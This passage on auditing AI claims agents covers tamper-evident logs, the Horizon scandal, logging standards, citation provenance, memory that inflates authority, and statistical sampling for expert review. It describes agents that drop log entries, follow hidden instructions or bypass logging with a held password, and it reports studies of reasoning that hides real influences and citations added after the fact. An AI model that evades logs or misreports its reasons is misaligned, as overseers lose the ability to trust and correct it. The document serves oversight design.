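The stored hash for the excess is still 269, but an auditor who recalculates it gets 319 and can see that the entry was altered. Someone could easily invent another entry with the same hash in this toy version, but real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which make that impractical.

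The person who changed the excess could also replace 269 with 319 and 143 with 493, making the chain consistent again. Digital signatures make this harder. The logging system signs its entries or hashes with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. Producing valid signatures for the false hashes requires the private key, so this protection fails if the key is stolen.

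An outside copy of the latest hash helps even then. If the office sends the hash 143 to its auditor at the end of the day, a rewritten chain that ends in 493 will not match it.

| Protection | What it guards against | What it fails to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only storage | Ordinary users changing or deleting entries | An administrator replacing the file |
| Hash chain | Changes to an entry without recalculating later hashes | Someone rebuilding the chain, or removing the newest entries |
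| Signatures | Forgery by anyone without the private key | A thief with the key, or removal of the newest entries |
| Outside copy of the latest hash | Rewriting or deleting anything recorded before the copy | Changes to entries added since the last copy |

The frequency of outside copies therefore matters. If the agents handle 250 claims an hour, an hourly copy could leave the newest entries for about 250 claims exposed. Protection also has to begin when the system writes the entry because, as Nian and colleagues note, a signature added in March can't show that nobody changed the record in January.

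### Horizon and the false record

None of these protections checks whether an entry was true when it was recorded. In 1999, the British Post Office began using Horizon, ordinary accounting software supplied by Fujitsu. Faults in Horizon created false shortfalls in branch accounts, and the Post Office treated the records as proof that subpostmasters, who ran the branches, had lost or stolen money. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data.

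In one fault, named after the Scottish branch of Dalmellington, the screen froze while a subpostmaster was confirming a delivery of cash, and each further press of the enter key recorded the delivery again. This created a false shortfall of 24,000 pounds. A hash chain would not have exposed the false entries, because it only detects changes made after an entry is recorded.

In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that Fujitsu staff could insert or alter branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Digital signatures might not have exposed such changes, because Fujitsu ran the system and would probably have held the signing keys. A copy held by the subpostmasters would have protected the records better.

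Courts at the time presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. Subpostmasters had little access to the technical records that might have provided that evidence. The public inquiry's first report, in July 2025, concluded that Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office still maintained that Horizon's data was always accurate.

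A claims office could make a similar mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose a software fault logs a retry as a second claim for the same tablet, and the office accuses the customer of fraud. Staff can't settle the dispute from the log alone, however well protected it is. They need to compare it with the bank's record and the customer's documents, check for known faults in the logging software, and give the customer a chance to challenge the entries.

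### Who writes the log

An agent should not write its own log unaided, because its mistakes would then affect both the action and the record of it. One browser agent, for example, recorded three items in a cart that held two. An agent might also leave out an entry because it lost track of a step or followed instructions hidden in a document.

The usual remedy is to have ordinary software around the agent write the log entries. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes an "action audit trail", which is code that runs automatically before and after each tool call and when a call fails. If the system crashes during a payment, the entry written beforehand still shows that the agent attempted it.

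Yu recommends recording the inputs of each call, but the paper's short code example records only details such as the time, session, function name and any error. A developer who copied the example unchanged could not check the 200-euro rule, because the log would not include the payment amount.

Logging by surrounding software also works only if the agent can't bypass that software. An agent that holds the payment system's password and can run its own commands may be able to pay someone without creating a log entry. The office should therefore store the password in the logging software, where the agent can't access it, and compare the log with the bank statement every day.

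Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, describes a stricter design in which agents can only propose changes and a central program accepts or refuses them. Only that program writes to the log, with one entry for each decision and a reason for every refusal. Suppose two agents share a budget of 100,000 dollars, and one tries to spend 45,000 and the other 60,000. Each amount fits the budget on its own, but the central program receives both proposals and refuses whichever would break the limit. It could also stop two claims agents from each paying the same repair bill.

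Sterling proves that this design records every decision faithfully and enforces its rules even if the agents make arbitrary proposals. The proof does not guarantee that the rules are well written or that signals from outside the system are recorded accurately. If the bank's reply reaches the central program garbled, the log will preserve a decision based on that error. In some versions, people with authority over the system can also write to the log, so the office would need to control their access too.

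### Stated reasons and exact replay

Yu also recommends recording the agent's reasoning, to show why it acted. This text is worth keeping because it can reveal an obvious mistake. For example, the phrase "first claim this calendar year" would show that the agent is counting the wrong period for the excess. But like the agent's other explanations, the recorded reasoning may omit what actually influenced the decision.

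In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers added hints to test questions and looked at cases in which a model used the hint to reach its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average. That model is now old, and a current claims agent might do better or worse. Even so, the log should label the agent's reasoning as the agent's statement and keep it separate from events that other systems confirmed.

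Suppose an agent refuses a claim because the receipt is handwritten, but writes that the evidence was "insufficient". Staff could learn more by rerunning the claim many times in a test system, with the same receipt in typed form, and comparing the results. To do this, they would need the exact inputs from the log.

Such a test may not reproduce the original run exactly, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same inputs can lead to different actions. The provider may also have withdrawn the model version, and the outside systems may have changed. Repeating the original tool calls could send the money again. Canale and Soulis could restart agents from a saved point because their back office was a simulation, but they still ran each continuation five times.

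A good log lets the office establish which documents the agent received, what it requested, what came back and who approved the payment. That is enough to decide whether the customer received the right amount, even if nobody can make the agent repeat its decision.

### Standards for logging

Two related standards cover the logging of AI systems, but neither was final by June 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and that the European standard, EN 18229-1, had reached public enquiry, when national standards bodies and others can comment. ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical foundation, and EN 18229-1 connects it to the EU's AI Act. The German standards body, DIN, also lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a final European draft on its project page for *Artificial intelligence*.

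According to StandICT.eu's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, ISO/IEC 24970 sets requirements for logging events, offers a supporting information model, and is meant to be used alongside a risk management system. *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, describes an earlier draft of the standard in more detail. That draft calls for log entries during normal operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. After an error, the log should include the failed operation, retries, fallbacks, escalation and recovery.

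This would cover much of the tablet claim, including the bank's missing reply. But the draft described by VDE does not require a fixed set of fields, so an office could follow its general structure and still leave out the approval identifier.

CEN's European draft, *prEN 18229-1*, went to enquiry on 28 May 2026, with publication planned for May 2027. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that doesn't occur, so an approval that never arrived would count. For the AI Act, it defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough of a system's operation to check that it matched the approved version and stayed within its intended purpose. That aim differs from checking every payment, so a log could show that the agent was the correct version doing its intended work, but not whether it followed the 200-euro rule.

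The European timetable may be shorter. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, adopted a temporary measure that lets AI standards skip the formal vote after a successful enquiry. If they apply it to this draft, comments from the enquiry will go into the next version, so the first published version may contain problems reviewers have already identified.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting data about running software, has conventions for generative AI that give common names to items such as the model, the tool and the identifier of a tool call, so that different products can produce compatible records. In late 2025, the project still marked these conventions as under development. By default, they left out the contents of messages and the inputs and results of tool calls, which may be sensitive. An office using those defaults would know that the agent had called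 the payment tool, but not that it had asked for 260 euros.

Monitoring systems built on OpenTelemetry also often keep only a sample of traces to save money. A sample is enough for measuring speed, but an action log must record every payment. OpenTelemetry's conventions standardise field names but do not protect entries from alteration, so the office would have to add that protection.

### Storage, privacy and surveillance

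Text entries take up little space. If the office handled 10,000 claims a week and each produced 30 entries of two kilobytes, it would store about 600 megabytes a week. Three photographs of three megabytes each per claim would add 90 gigabytes a week, or nearly five terabytes a year. The office can limit the growth by storing each file once and putting only its location and hash in the log.

Privacy is a harder problem, because a detailed log puts people's bank details, photographs and personal circumstances in one place. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full audit records can conflict with the principle of data minimisation, under which organisations should collect and keep only the personal data they need. They mention redaction, restricted access and selective recording as possible remedies, but do not show which would leave enough evidence for an audit. Sterling treats the log's confidentiality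 as out of scope.

Deleting personal data can also break a hash chain. If the office removes an entry that contains a customer's address, an auditor can no longer recalculate the hash that depended on it. To avoid this, the office can keep the address in a separate file and put only a hash in the log. It should add a long random number to the address before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess addresses until one matched. The office can then delete the address and the random number without breaking the chain.

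After that, however, nobody can check a rule that depends on the address. The office should therefore set different retention periods for different fields. It might delete a photograph after the period for complaints ends but keep the amount and approval identifier for longer. According to VDE, the draft international standard calls for long-term storage only of logs needed for legal or regulatory purposes, with controls on who can read, write and delete them. Harm can emerge slowly, so where a hazard could cause irreversible harm, CEN's draft would have organisations keep logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause.

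An action log also records how staff work. The entry for approval A-881 shows when reviewer 7 made her decision, and thousands of such entries would show how quickly she works and how often she refuses. Some of this information is useful. In another hypothetical case from Ojewale and colleagues, a hospital investigating missed follow-up care needs to know how often doctors accepted an AI system's draft notes with few changes. But a claims manager who uses the same kind of data to reward the fastest reviewers will encourage the quick approvals that the log was supposed to expose.

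Without any record of reviewers' identities, the office could not establish who approved a disputed payment. It could instead record each reviewer as a number and have someone outside the claims team keep the list of names. Managers could then study review times across the whole team, but would need to give a reason, recorded in the log, to learn a reviewer's name.

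## Tracing outputs to their sources

An action log lists events in time order. It might show that an agent opened a policy document at 10:04 and refused a claim at 10:05, but not whether the document influenced the refusal. Provenance is the recorded chain from an output back to the data, steps, instructions and model version that produced it. With good provenance, a reviewer can trace a sentence in a refusal letter to the clause, photograph or remark it was based on.

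### What a citation does and doesn't establish

Suppose a customer claims 180 euros for a tablet repair and sends a handwritten receipt. The customer reported the damage after 41 days, and clause 7.2 of the policy lets the office refuse claims reported after 30 days. The agent refuses the claim and cites clause 7.2.

The agent retrieved the clause, which means the model received its text. The letter cites the clause, which supports the refusal because 41 days is over the limit. But the clause may not have influenced the decision, since the office rarely enforces the limit and the agent pays most claims that are just as late. To find out what led to the refusal, staff could rerun the claim as they would to test an agent's stated reason, but in four versions with 20 runs each.

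| | Reported after 41 days | Reported after 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten receipt | 19 of 20 refused | 18 of 20 refused |
| Typed receipt | 2 of 20 refused | 1 of 20 refused |

In this example, changing the date makes almost no difference, while typing the receipt nearly always gets the customer paid. The letter gives a valid ground for refusal, but not the actual reason. A reviewer who checked the citation would find nothing wrong.

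Staff need all four versions because changing one fact at a time can mislead them. If lateness and handwriting were each enough for a refusal, removing only one would not change the result, and staff might conclude that neither mattered.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement. A faithful citation must also point to a document that the model received and that had a causal effect on the statement. A model may know from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, write that down, and then cite a document that agrees. The paper calls this post-rationalization, and the result looks exactly like an answer that came from the document.

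Finding a source that supports the agent's output is often enough to settle a single payment. Knowing which sources influenced the output matters more when the office has discretion, as with late claims, or wants to predict how the agent will treat the next customer.

### From document to decision

A link has to identify one particular document. *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* (Tow Center for Digital Journalism, March 2025) reported that search tools invented links and cited copied versions of articles. An insurer has a similar problem if a letter cites "the tablet policy" and the terms change every July. The link should name the version, and the insurer has to keep the old versions.

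A reference should also point to a specific passage, since a reviewer can't quickly check a reference to a 30-page policy. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a service from Anthropic that returns references precise to the character in the source document. If ordinary software then copies the passage from the stored file, the agent can't misquote it.

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published PROV, a general model for connecting such records. PROV has three kinds of item: entities, such as documents; activities, such as assessing a claim; and agents, the people, organisations or programs responsible. A claims manager and the AI agent are therefore both "agents" in PROV. Links between these items form a graph.

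Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of provenance for AI agents, add links for support, contradiction and dependence. They also ask how each link came to exist, because software can record some links directly, while others are an agent's own statement or somebody's later judgment. The graph for the refused tablet claim might contain these links:

| From | Link | To | How the office knows |
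|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | used | Claim form, receipt, clause 7.2 of the July 2026 terms | Software recorded it |
| Claims agent, with its model and instruction versions | performed | Assessment | Software recorded it |
| Claims agent | acted for | Claims manager | The office recorded it |
| Assessment | generated | Refusal letter | Software recorded it |
| "41 days" in the letter | derives from | Two dates on the claim form | A program recalculated it |
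| Refusal letter | cites | Clause 7.2 | The agent stated it |
| Clause 7.2 | supports | Refusal | A reviewer judged it |
| Refusal | depended on | Handwritten receipt | Staff inferred it from the reruns |

A more detailed log would not supply the last two links. Wang and colleagues point out that no level of logging reveals dependence. Someone has to establish it by changing an input and rerunning the case, or by tracking how information flows through the system. They recommend keeping the log at the level of individual steps and spending the money on the ability to rerun cases and on consistent human judgments of support.

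### How often sources support the statements

In early measurements, the sources that language models cited often did not fully support their answers. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions with the SourceCheckup tool. Between 50% and 90% of the responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

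Onweller and colleagues tested 14 newer models on research questions that required many web sources. They checked whether each cited link worked, whether the page was about the right subject, and whether it supported the statement it was cited for. The results for four of the models show how much these three measures can differ.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the statement |
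|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Someone who clicks a link and sees a page on the right subject has therefore learned little about whether the statement is true.

When Onweller and colleagues let models search more by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of statements supported by their cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the cited pages were still relevant. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources.

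Some of the failures may come from how the researchers counted them. They applied a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier uncited sentence in it, including sentences the citation may not have been meant to cover. An AI judge decided whether a page supported a statement, though people reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgments to calibrate it. Developers have since released newer models, and a claims letter that relies on one form and one policy is an easier task than a web report, so the office would need to measure support in its own letters.

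Citations can also leave out material that the model read. According to *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, a study of about 14,000 conversations from 2025, Perplexity's Sonar visited about ten relevant pages per query and cited three or four. Some of the uncited pages may have repeated the cited ones. But in a disputed claim, the uncited document could be a letter from the customer that contradicts the decision, so the reviewer should see a list, taken from the log, of everything the agent retrieved.

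### Citations attached after the answer

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model built to answer questions with citations, for post-rationalization. They took a few words from one of its answers, added them to another document that didn't support the answer, and asked the question again. In cases where the model repeated the statement, it cited the altered document 57% of the time if the document was relevant but previously uncited, and 12% of the time if it was randomly chosen.

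Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the cartoon summary, even though the article was still available. This happened for 9% to 15% of statements on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia and 3% on a set based on other web pages.

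Khan and Bhuyan also checked how often the model cited each document without the added words. With the added words, the model cited documents it had already cited for some other sentence 79% to 90% of the time. But it had cited all of these before the words were added, so the high rate does not show that the words caused the citations. This casts doubt on the 55% that Wallat and colleagues reported for such documents, but not on their 57% for documents the model had not cited.

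Three search agents did not cite more faithfully after being trained from the same small model with rewards for correct answers. The experiment could have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so a smaller improvement remains possible.

A citation that moves in this way follows the wording of a document rather than its meaning, so it is poor evidence of where the answer came from. The model may still have used the original document to form the answer. Even when a citation doesn't move, the model may have added it after forming the answer. Nobody can infer the rate for a current claims agent from these older models, but an office could use the same method by copying "reported after 30 days" into an irrelevant clause in a test system and checking whether the agent starts citing that clause.

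### Handovers between agents

A source can also get lost when several agents share the work. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied three open-source systems in which some agents search the web, others take notes and another assembles a report. By comparing each agent's output with its input, they could find where an error began. An agent might make an unsupported statement, rely on a note without a citation, drop a citation altogether or carry over only some of the sources.

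In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 3.8% of excerpts from single documents had a fault. The rate was 62% for sentences in summaries that combined several documents and 71% in the researcher agents' notes. The agent that assembled the report had a lower fault rate, 31%, but introduced 85% of the errors that reached the final version. Most of these were missing or incomplete citations, and about 30% were unsupported statements.

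In separate tests, Hirsch and colleagues then gave the assembling agent the original excerpts instead of the notes, or told it not to use information without a citation. Each change raised the share of statements supported by their citations from 64.5% to about 70%. The standard errors were three to four percentage points, so the true gain could be considerably smaller or larger. The excerpts seem the better choice for a claims office because they also let a reviewer see the original words. An agent that summarises a claim for another to decide should also pass on the invoice line and its identifier.

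### Memory that loses who said what

Many agents keep notes from one case to the next. To save space, a language model condenses past conversations into short statements, a step called consolidation. Suppose a repair shop writes that a customer "should probably be exempt" from the 50-euro excess. The memory may keep only "customer is exempt from the excess". When the customer next claims 240 euros, the agent pays the full amount instead of 190 euros. It relies on its memory even though the shop's original message is still in the log.

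Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested whether an agent's memories imply more authority than their sources had, using 350 pairs of customer-service histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same key fact, but in one the user stated it, and in the other it came from a source that couldn't authorise the later action. The researchers combined seven ways of writing memories with seven models. Some memories implied too much authority in 48 of the 49 combinations, and the one exception had stored none of the unauthorised facts.

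When models received memories with no record of their source, they took the unauthorised action about half the time. Zhan and colleagues then had a model identify the message behind each memory, and used the sender's role to label what the memory could authorise. In a test of the whole process, unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero. Success on legitimate tasks was low, at about 40%, with or without the labels.

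Labels were less effective in *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026), an experiment in which agents decided who could access a computer system. The agents usually acted on a confidently worded memory such as "Alice's clearance is admin", whether or not it named a source, and were much more careful with "Alice is probably an admin". Marking a memory "unverified" helped with some models and made no difference with others. Telling agents to distrust the memory made them escalate every request, even when the memory was correct.

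The two results may differ because Zhan and colleagues' labels specified what a memory could authorise, while "unverified" only expressed doubt. Zhan and colleagues had also picked the model that respected such labels best. Kwon's remedy doesn't depend on labels. It lets the agent check a reliable staff directory, and the three models tested this way made every decision correctly. Similarly, the insurer's payment system could block removal of the excess unless the cover database contains a waiver.

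An agent's own suggestions can cause the same trouble. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) found that memory could make an assistant's proposal look like an instruction from a user who had never accepted it. A claims agent might offer a voucher, get no reply, and later act on a memory that the customer prefers vouchers.

Sometimes a memory loses its source because of ordinary programming. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes software that merged similar notes and rebuilt their details from a fixed list of fields. It silently dropped every field not on the list, including the count of observations supporting each note. The developers now run an automatic test to check that this support survives merging. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, go further and store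 raw evidence, search cues and factual claims separately, so that only a claim backed by evidence can count as a fact. Even a memory that keeps its source can lose a detail. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, warn that consolidation can delete the exact date or identifier a later action needs, while the summary still scores well on recall tests.

### What current systems record

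Most systems cover only part of this chain. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found that tools for checking citations mostly compare final answers with retrieved documents and leave out memory and tool calls. Security tools often track where the inputs to a tool call came from, but don't check whether the evidence supports the agent's claims. All the memory systems they reviewed could at least partly trace what the agent wrote and retrieved, but none fully handled conflicting memories or checked memories against evidence.

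None of the 25 benchmark entries in the survey tests the complete chain, from evidence and tool results through memory to the final action and its repair. Wang and colleagues argue that filling this gap would require researchers to publish replayable runs with the correct links marked, rather than more tasks like the existing ones. The survey began with 15 chosen works and followed citations from there, so it may have missed a suitable benchmark.

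An insurer therefore can't choose an agent by its overall provenance score. It could instead take 20 old refusal letters and ask someone outside the team to trace every factual statement to its source.

### False references and the cost of checking

In 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review it had commissioned from the consulting firm Deloitte for about 440,000 Australian dollars. The review examined a system that penalises jobseekers who do not meet the conditions of their welfare payments. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

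The department said that the substance and recommendations of the review had not changed. If so, the recommendations did not depend on the false references, which only made them look better supported. Looking up the titles would have exposed the problem before publication. False references can get past both a large firm and its client, though we can't tell from one case how often this happens.

The main objection to adding links is that they make people more confident without making them check. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health information, argues that citations can merely make an answer seem traceable, because checking them is an extra task once the reader has a convenient answer. In the Microsoft research on reviewing finished work, people who missed an error were more confident when the display linked requirements to evidence. The objection is persuasive where a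 link is only for show, but weaker where a program checks it or a reviewer can do so in a few seconds.

The time needed to check sources depends heavily on how they are displayed. Suppose a letter contains six factual statements. If each link opens a long policy and the reviewer takes two minutes to find the passage, checking all six takes 12 of the 15 minutes available for a careful review. If the exact passage appears beside each statement and each comparison takes ten seconds, checking all six takes one minute. The office can save more time by linking only the facts that determine the payment, such as the date of damage and the excess.

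Software can do some of the checking before a person sees the letter. With six links for each of 10,000 claims, there are 60,000 links to check each week. Ordinary programs can confirm that every cited document exists and contains the quoted words. Judging whether a passage supports a statement takes a language model, but a small one may be enough. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) reports that small checking models match large ones on this task at a fraction of the cost. Even so, false alarms would add up quickly across 60,000 links, so the office might begin with refusals.

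Checking influence takes much more work. The tablet claim took 80 test runs, and doing the same for every claim would take 800,000 a week. Reruns are therefore better kept for disputed refusals and suspected patterns, such as in how the agent treats handwritten receipts.

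## Sampling decisions for expert review

Source checks and reruns can explain a refusal that someone has already singled out, but they don't show how many other claims the agents got wrong. To estimate that, the office needs experts to decide an audit sample of claims again. In the simplest kind of sample, every claim has the same chance of selection.

Reviewers use escalation to find bad cases and random sampling to estimate how many exist. Suppose 200 of the week's 10,000 claims are wrong. Staff who review the 400 claims with the highest risk scores might find 80 of the errors, while 400 random claims would contain only about 8. Random sampling is therefore a slow way to correct individual claims. But the 20% error rate among the escalated claims doesn't show whether the other 9,600 contain 120 errors or 1,200.

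Complaints don't fill that gap because they rarely reveal overpayments. A convenient batch, such as the first 400 claims on Monday, doesn't fill it either, because it may include more weekend accidents than batches from later in the week.

### What 400 reviews can show

If experts find 8 errors in 400 random claims, the estimated error rate is 2%. The usual 95% interval around an estimate *p* from *n* reviews is

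*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here the square root is 0.7 percentage points, so the interval runs from 0.6% to 3.4%, or from roughly 60 to 340 wrong claims a week. If the office drew many such samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The formula is rough when errors are few. The Wilson method is more accurate in that case and gives an interval of 1.0% to 3.9%.

Precision depends mostly on the number of reviews and hardly at all on the share of claims reviewed. If the office grew to 100,000 claims a week, 400 reviews would be almost as informative as they are now. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many reviews. The office could get them by combining four weeks, which would narrow the interval to between 1.3% and 2.7%, provided the agents, the policy and the mix of claims stayed the same. It should fix the number of weeks in advance, because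 ordinary confidence intervals lose their guaranteed coverage if people stop sampling when they like the result. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) addresses this problem.

An agent may still be making errors when reviewers find none in a sample. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance that 300 random claims are all correct is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so 1% is the upper 95% bound. When no errors are found, dividing three by the number of reviews gives approximately this bound. An agent that handles 10,000 claims a week could therefore get about 100 of them wrong each week even if all 300 claims in the sample were correct.

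### Reviewing risky claims more often

A stratified sample divides the claims into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. A risk-weighted sample gives claims with higher risk scores a higher chance of selection. Both methods can find more errors than a simple random sample, but a plain count of those errors would exaggerate the error rate.

To correct for this, the office weights each reviewed claim by one divided by its chance of selection (an inverse-probability weight). Suppose 1,000 high-risk claims contain 110 errors, and 9,000 low-risk claims contain 90. Staff review 100 high-risk claims, so each stands for 10, and 300 low-risk claims, so each stands for 30. They can expect to find 11 errors in the high-risk group and 3 in the low-risk group. The unweighted error rate would be 14 out of 400, or 3.5%. Applying the weights gives an estimate of 11 × 10 + 3 × 30 = 200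 errors in 10,000 claims, or 2%.

| How staff spend 400 reviews | Errors they can expect to find | 95% interval around 2% |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all claims | 8 | ± 1.4 points |
| 100 high-risk, 300 low-risk | 14 | ± 1.2 points |
| 300 high-risk, 100 low-risk | 34 | ± 1.8 points |

Reviewing 300 high-risk claims finds the most errors but gives the least precise estimate. Staff can expect to find only one error among the 100 low-risk claims they review, and it counts as 90 errors in the estimate. If they find none, the estimate falls from 200 errors to 110, and if they find two, it rises to 290.

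The problem gets worse if the office chooses claims by the agent's stated confidence. A claim with a 1-in-1,000 chance of selection counts as 1,000 errors if it is wrong, which adds 10 points to the estimated rate. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) found that language models were often overconfident when labelling text, so sampling by confidence produced very small selection chances and wide confidence intervals. A more cautious mix of confidence-based and uniform sampling was almost never worse than either on its own. Weighting cannot correct for claims that have no chance of selection, so every claim needs some chance. The office could set a minimum of 1 in 100, which would also give some of the same protection as the mixed method.

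The same estimate can include escalated claims. Suppose staff review all 250 escalated claims and find that the agent would have decided 70 of them wrongly. They also review a random sample of 150 of the other 9,750 claims and find 2 errors. Each escalated claim has a weight of 1 and each randomly sampled claim has a weight of 65 (9,750 / 150), so the estimate is 70 + 2 × 65 = 200 errors. This method corrects many more claims than a purely random sample, but the interval for the weekly estimate is about ±1.8 percentage points.

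### Using a small human sample to correct machine labels

An automated checker can label all 10,000 claims as right or wrong, though its labels may be biased. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small human sample to measure that bias and remove it:

estimate = checker's error rate on all claims + (experts' rate − checker's rate on the sample)

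Over five weeks, the checker might mark 600 of the office's 50,000 claims wrong, or 1.2%, while experts decide a random 2,000 of the claims again. If the experts' error rate on that sample is 0.8 percentage points higher than the checker's rate on the same sample, the estimated error rate for all claims is 2.0%.

| | Experts: wrong | Experts: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker: wrong | 20 | 4 | 24 |
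| Checker: right | 20 | 1,956 | 1,976 |
| Total | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |

The experts' decisions alone would also give an estimate of 2.0%, with an interval from 1.4% to 2.6%. Adding the checker's labels narrows the interval to about 1.5% to 2.5%. The office would need around 3,300 expert reviews to get the same precision without the checker.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this estimate is unbiased at any sample size, as long as the human labels are correct and come from a random sample. The checker doesn't have to be good, because the experts' sample corrects, on average, for the errors the checker misses. This holds even if the checker shares the agent's blind spots, a risk that *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) raises for auditors built on the same model.

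A bad checker makes the estimate less precise. If it marked a random 5% of claims wrong, the interval would widen from ± 0.6 points with experts alone to ± 1.1. Statisticians can reduce the checker's influence by multiplying its part of the correction by a number *b*, where 0 ignores the checker and 1 applies the full correction. But they have to estimate the best *b* from the same few human labels, which adds uncertainty.

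*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that the method can do worse than ordinary statistics when there are very few labels, and sets a minimum of 15 labels. That is far too few for the claims office, because with a 2% error rate, a random sample of 15 claims has a 74% chance of containing no errors.

Grouping decisions by the checker's scores before sampling is a simpler way to use those scores and may capture most of the benefit. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) used existing collections of human judgments to compare several ways of choosing and combining labels. They sorted AI responses into ten groups by automatic score and sampled each group in proportion to its size. With this sampling in place, the best fixed correction of the kind they tested reduced the mean squared error, a measure of how far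 estimates fall from the truth, by only 1% to 5%.

Reviewing some groups more heavily sometimes helped more, but it backfired where the automatic scores were confident and people's judgments varied. Using a first batch of labels to choose how heavily to review each group was also unreliable. A cautious version of this method improved the estimates for 17 of 19 question-answering systems but in only one of eight tests on human preferences. Even for the question-answering systems, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

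Liu and colleagues recommend starting by sampling each score group in proportion to its size. This seems sound for an office without a statistician, although their main comparisons used human labels for a quarter of the items. The claims office can review only 4%, and most of its score groups would contain very few errors. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) helps explain when a more elaborate method is worthwhile. The gains depend on how wrong the cheaper rater is, how much the expert's ratings vary, and how unevenly the cheaper rater's errors are spread.

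### PairAudit and the search for overlooked errors

An office may care more about correcting errors than about measuring them. *PAIRAUDIT* (Tao and Jiang, 2026) aims to correct errors made by software that detects attacks on computer networks. Reviewers can check 10% of the cases and would normally choose those the software is least certain about. This misses new kinds of attack that the software confidently classifies as harmless.

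PairAudit looks for predictions that form an unusual pattern with those of connected cases. It allows for normal patterns; for example, a legitimate shared server may connect to many infected devices. To test whether changing the review queue would help, reviewers first check random pairs, each with one case from the existing queue and one proposed replacement. If the replacements contain clearly more errors, they fill up to a third of the queue. The test reviews count towards the budget.

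| Data | Errors corrected by reviewing uncertain cases | With PairAudit | With Trust Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW | 225 | 328 | 201 |
| CICIDS | 1,098 | 1,887 | 1,984 |
| X-IIoTID | 440 | 781 | 399 |
| TON | 383 | 463 | 550 |

Trust Score, an older method that compares each case with known examples, corrected more errors than PairAudit on two of the four datasets but did worse than the ordinary queue on the other two. PairAudit's paired test used 5% to 7% of the budget. On a fifth dataset, where the proposed change was harmful, PairAudit rejected it every time but lost about 23 of 1,120 corrections in doing so.

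Tao and Jiang deliberately left certain attacks out of the software's training and chose the tasks retrospectively. They also assumed that reviewers never make mistakes and that every error matters equally. An insurer could use the paired test without the rest of the method. To try out a new escalation trigger, staff might review 20 claims that it selects and 20 from the bottom of the current queue. The results would help them choose a queue but wouldn't show the overall error rate, because the claims aren't a random sample.

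### When the experts are wrong

All these calculations assume that the experts' answers are correct. Suppose the experts miss a quarter of the agent's errors and wrongly find fault with 1% of its correct decisions. If they reviewed all 10,000 claims, they would report 150 real errors and 98 false ones, a rate of 2.5% when the true rate is 2%. A larger sample would narrow the interval around 2.5% without correcting this bias.

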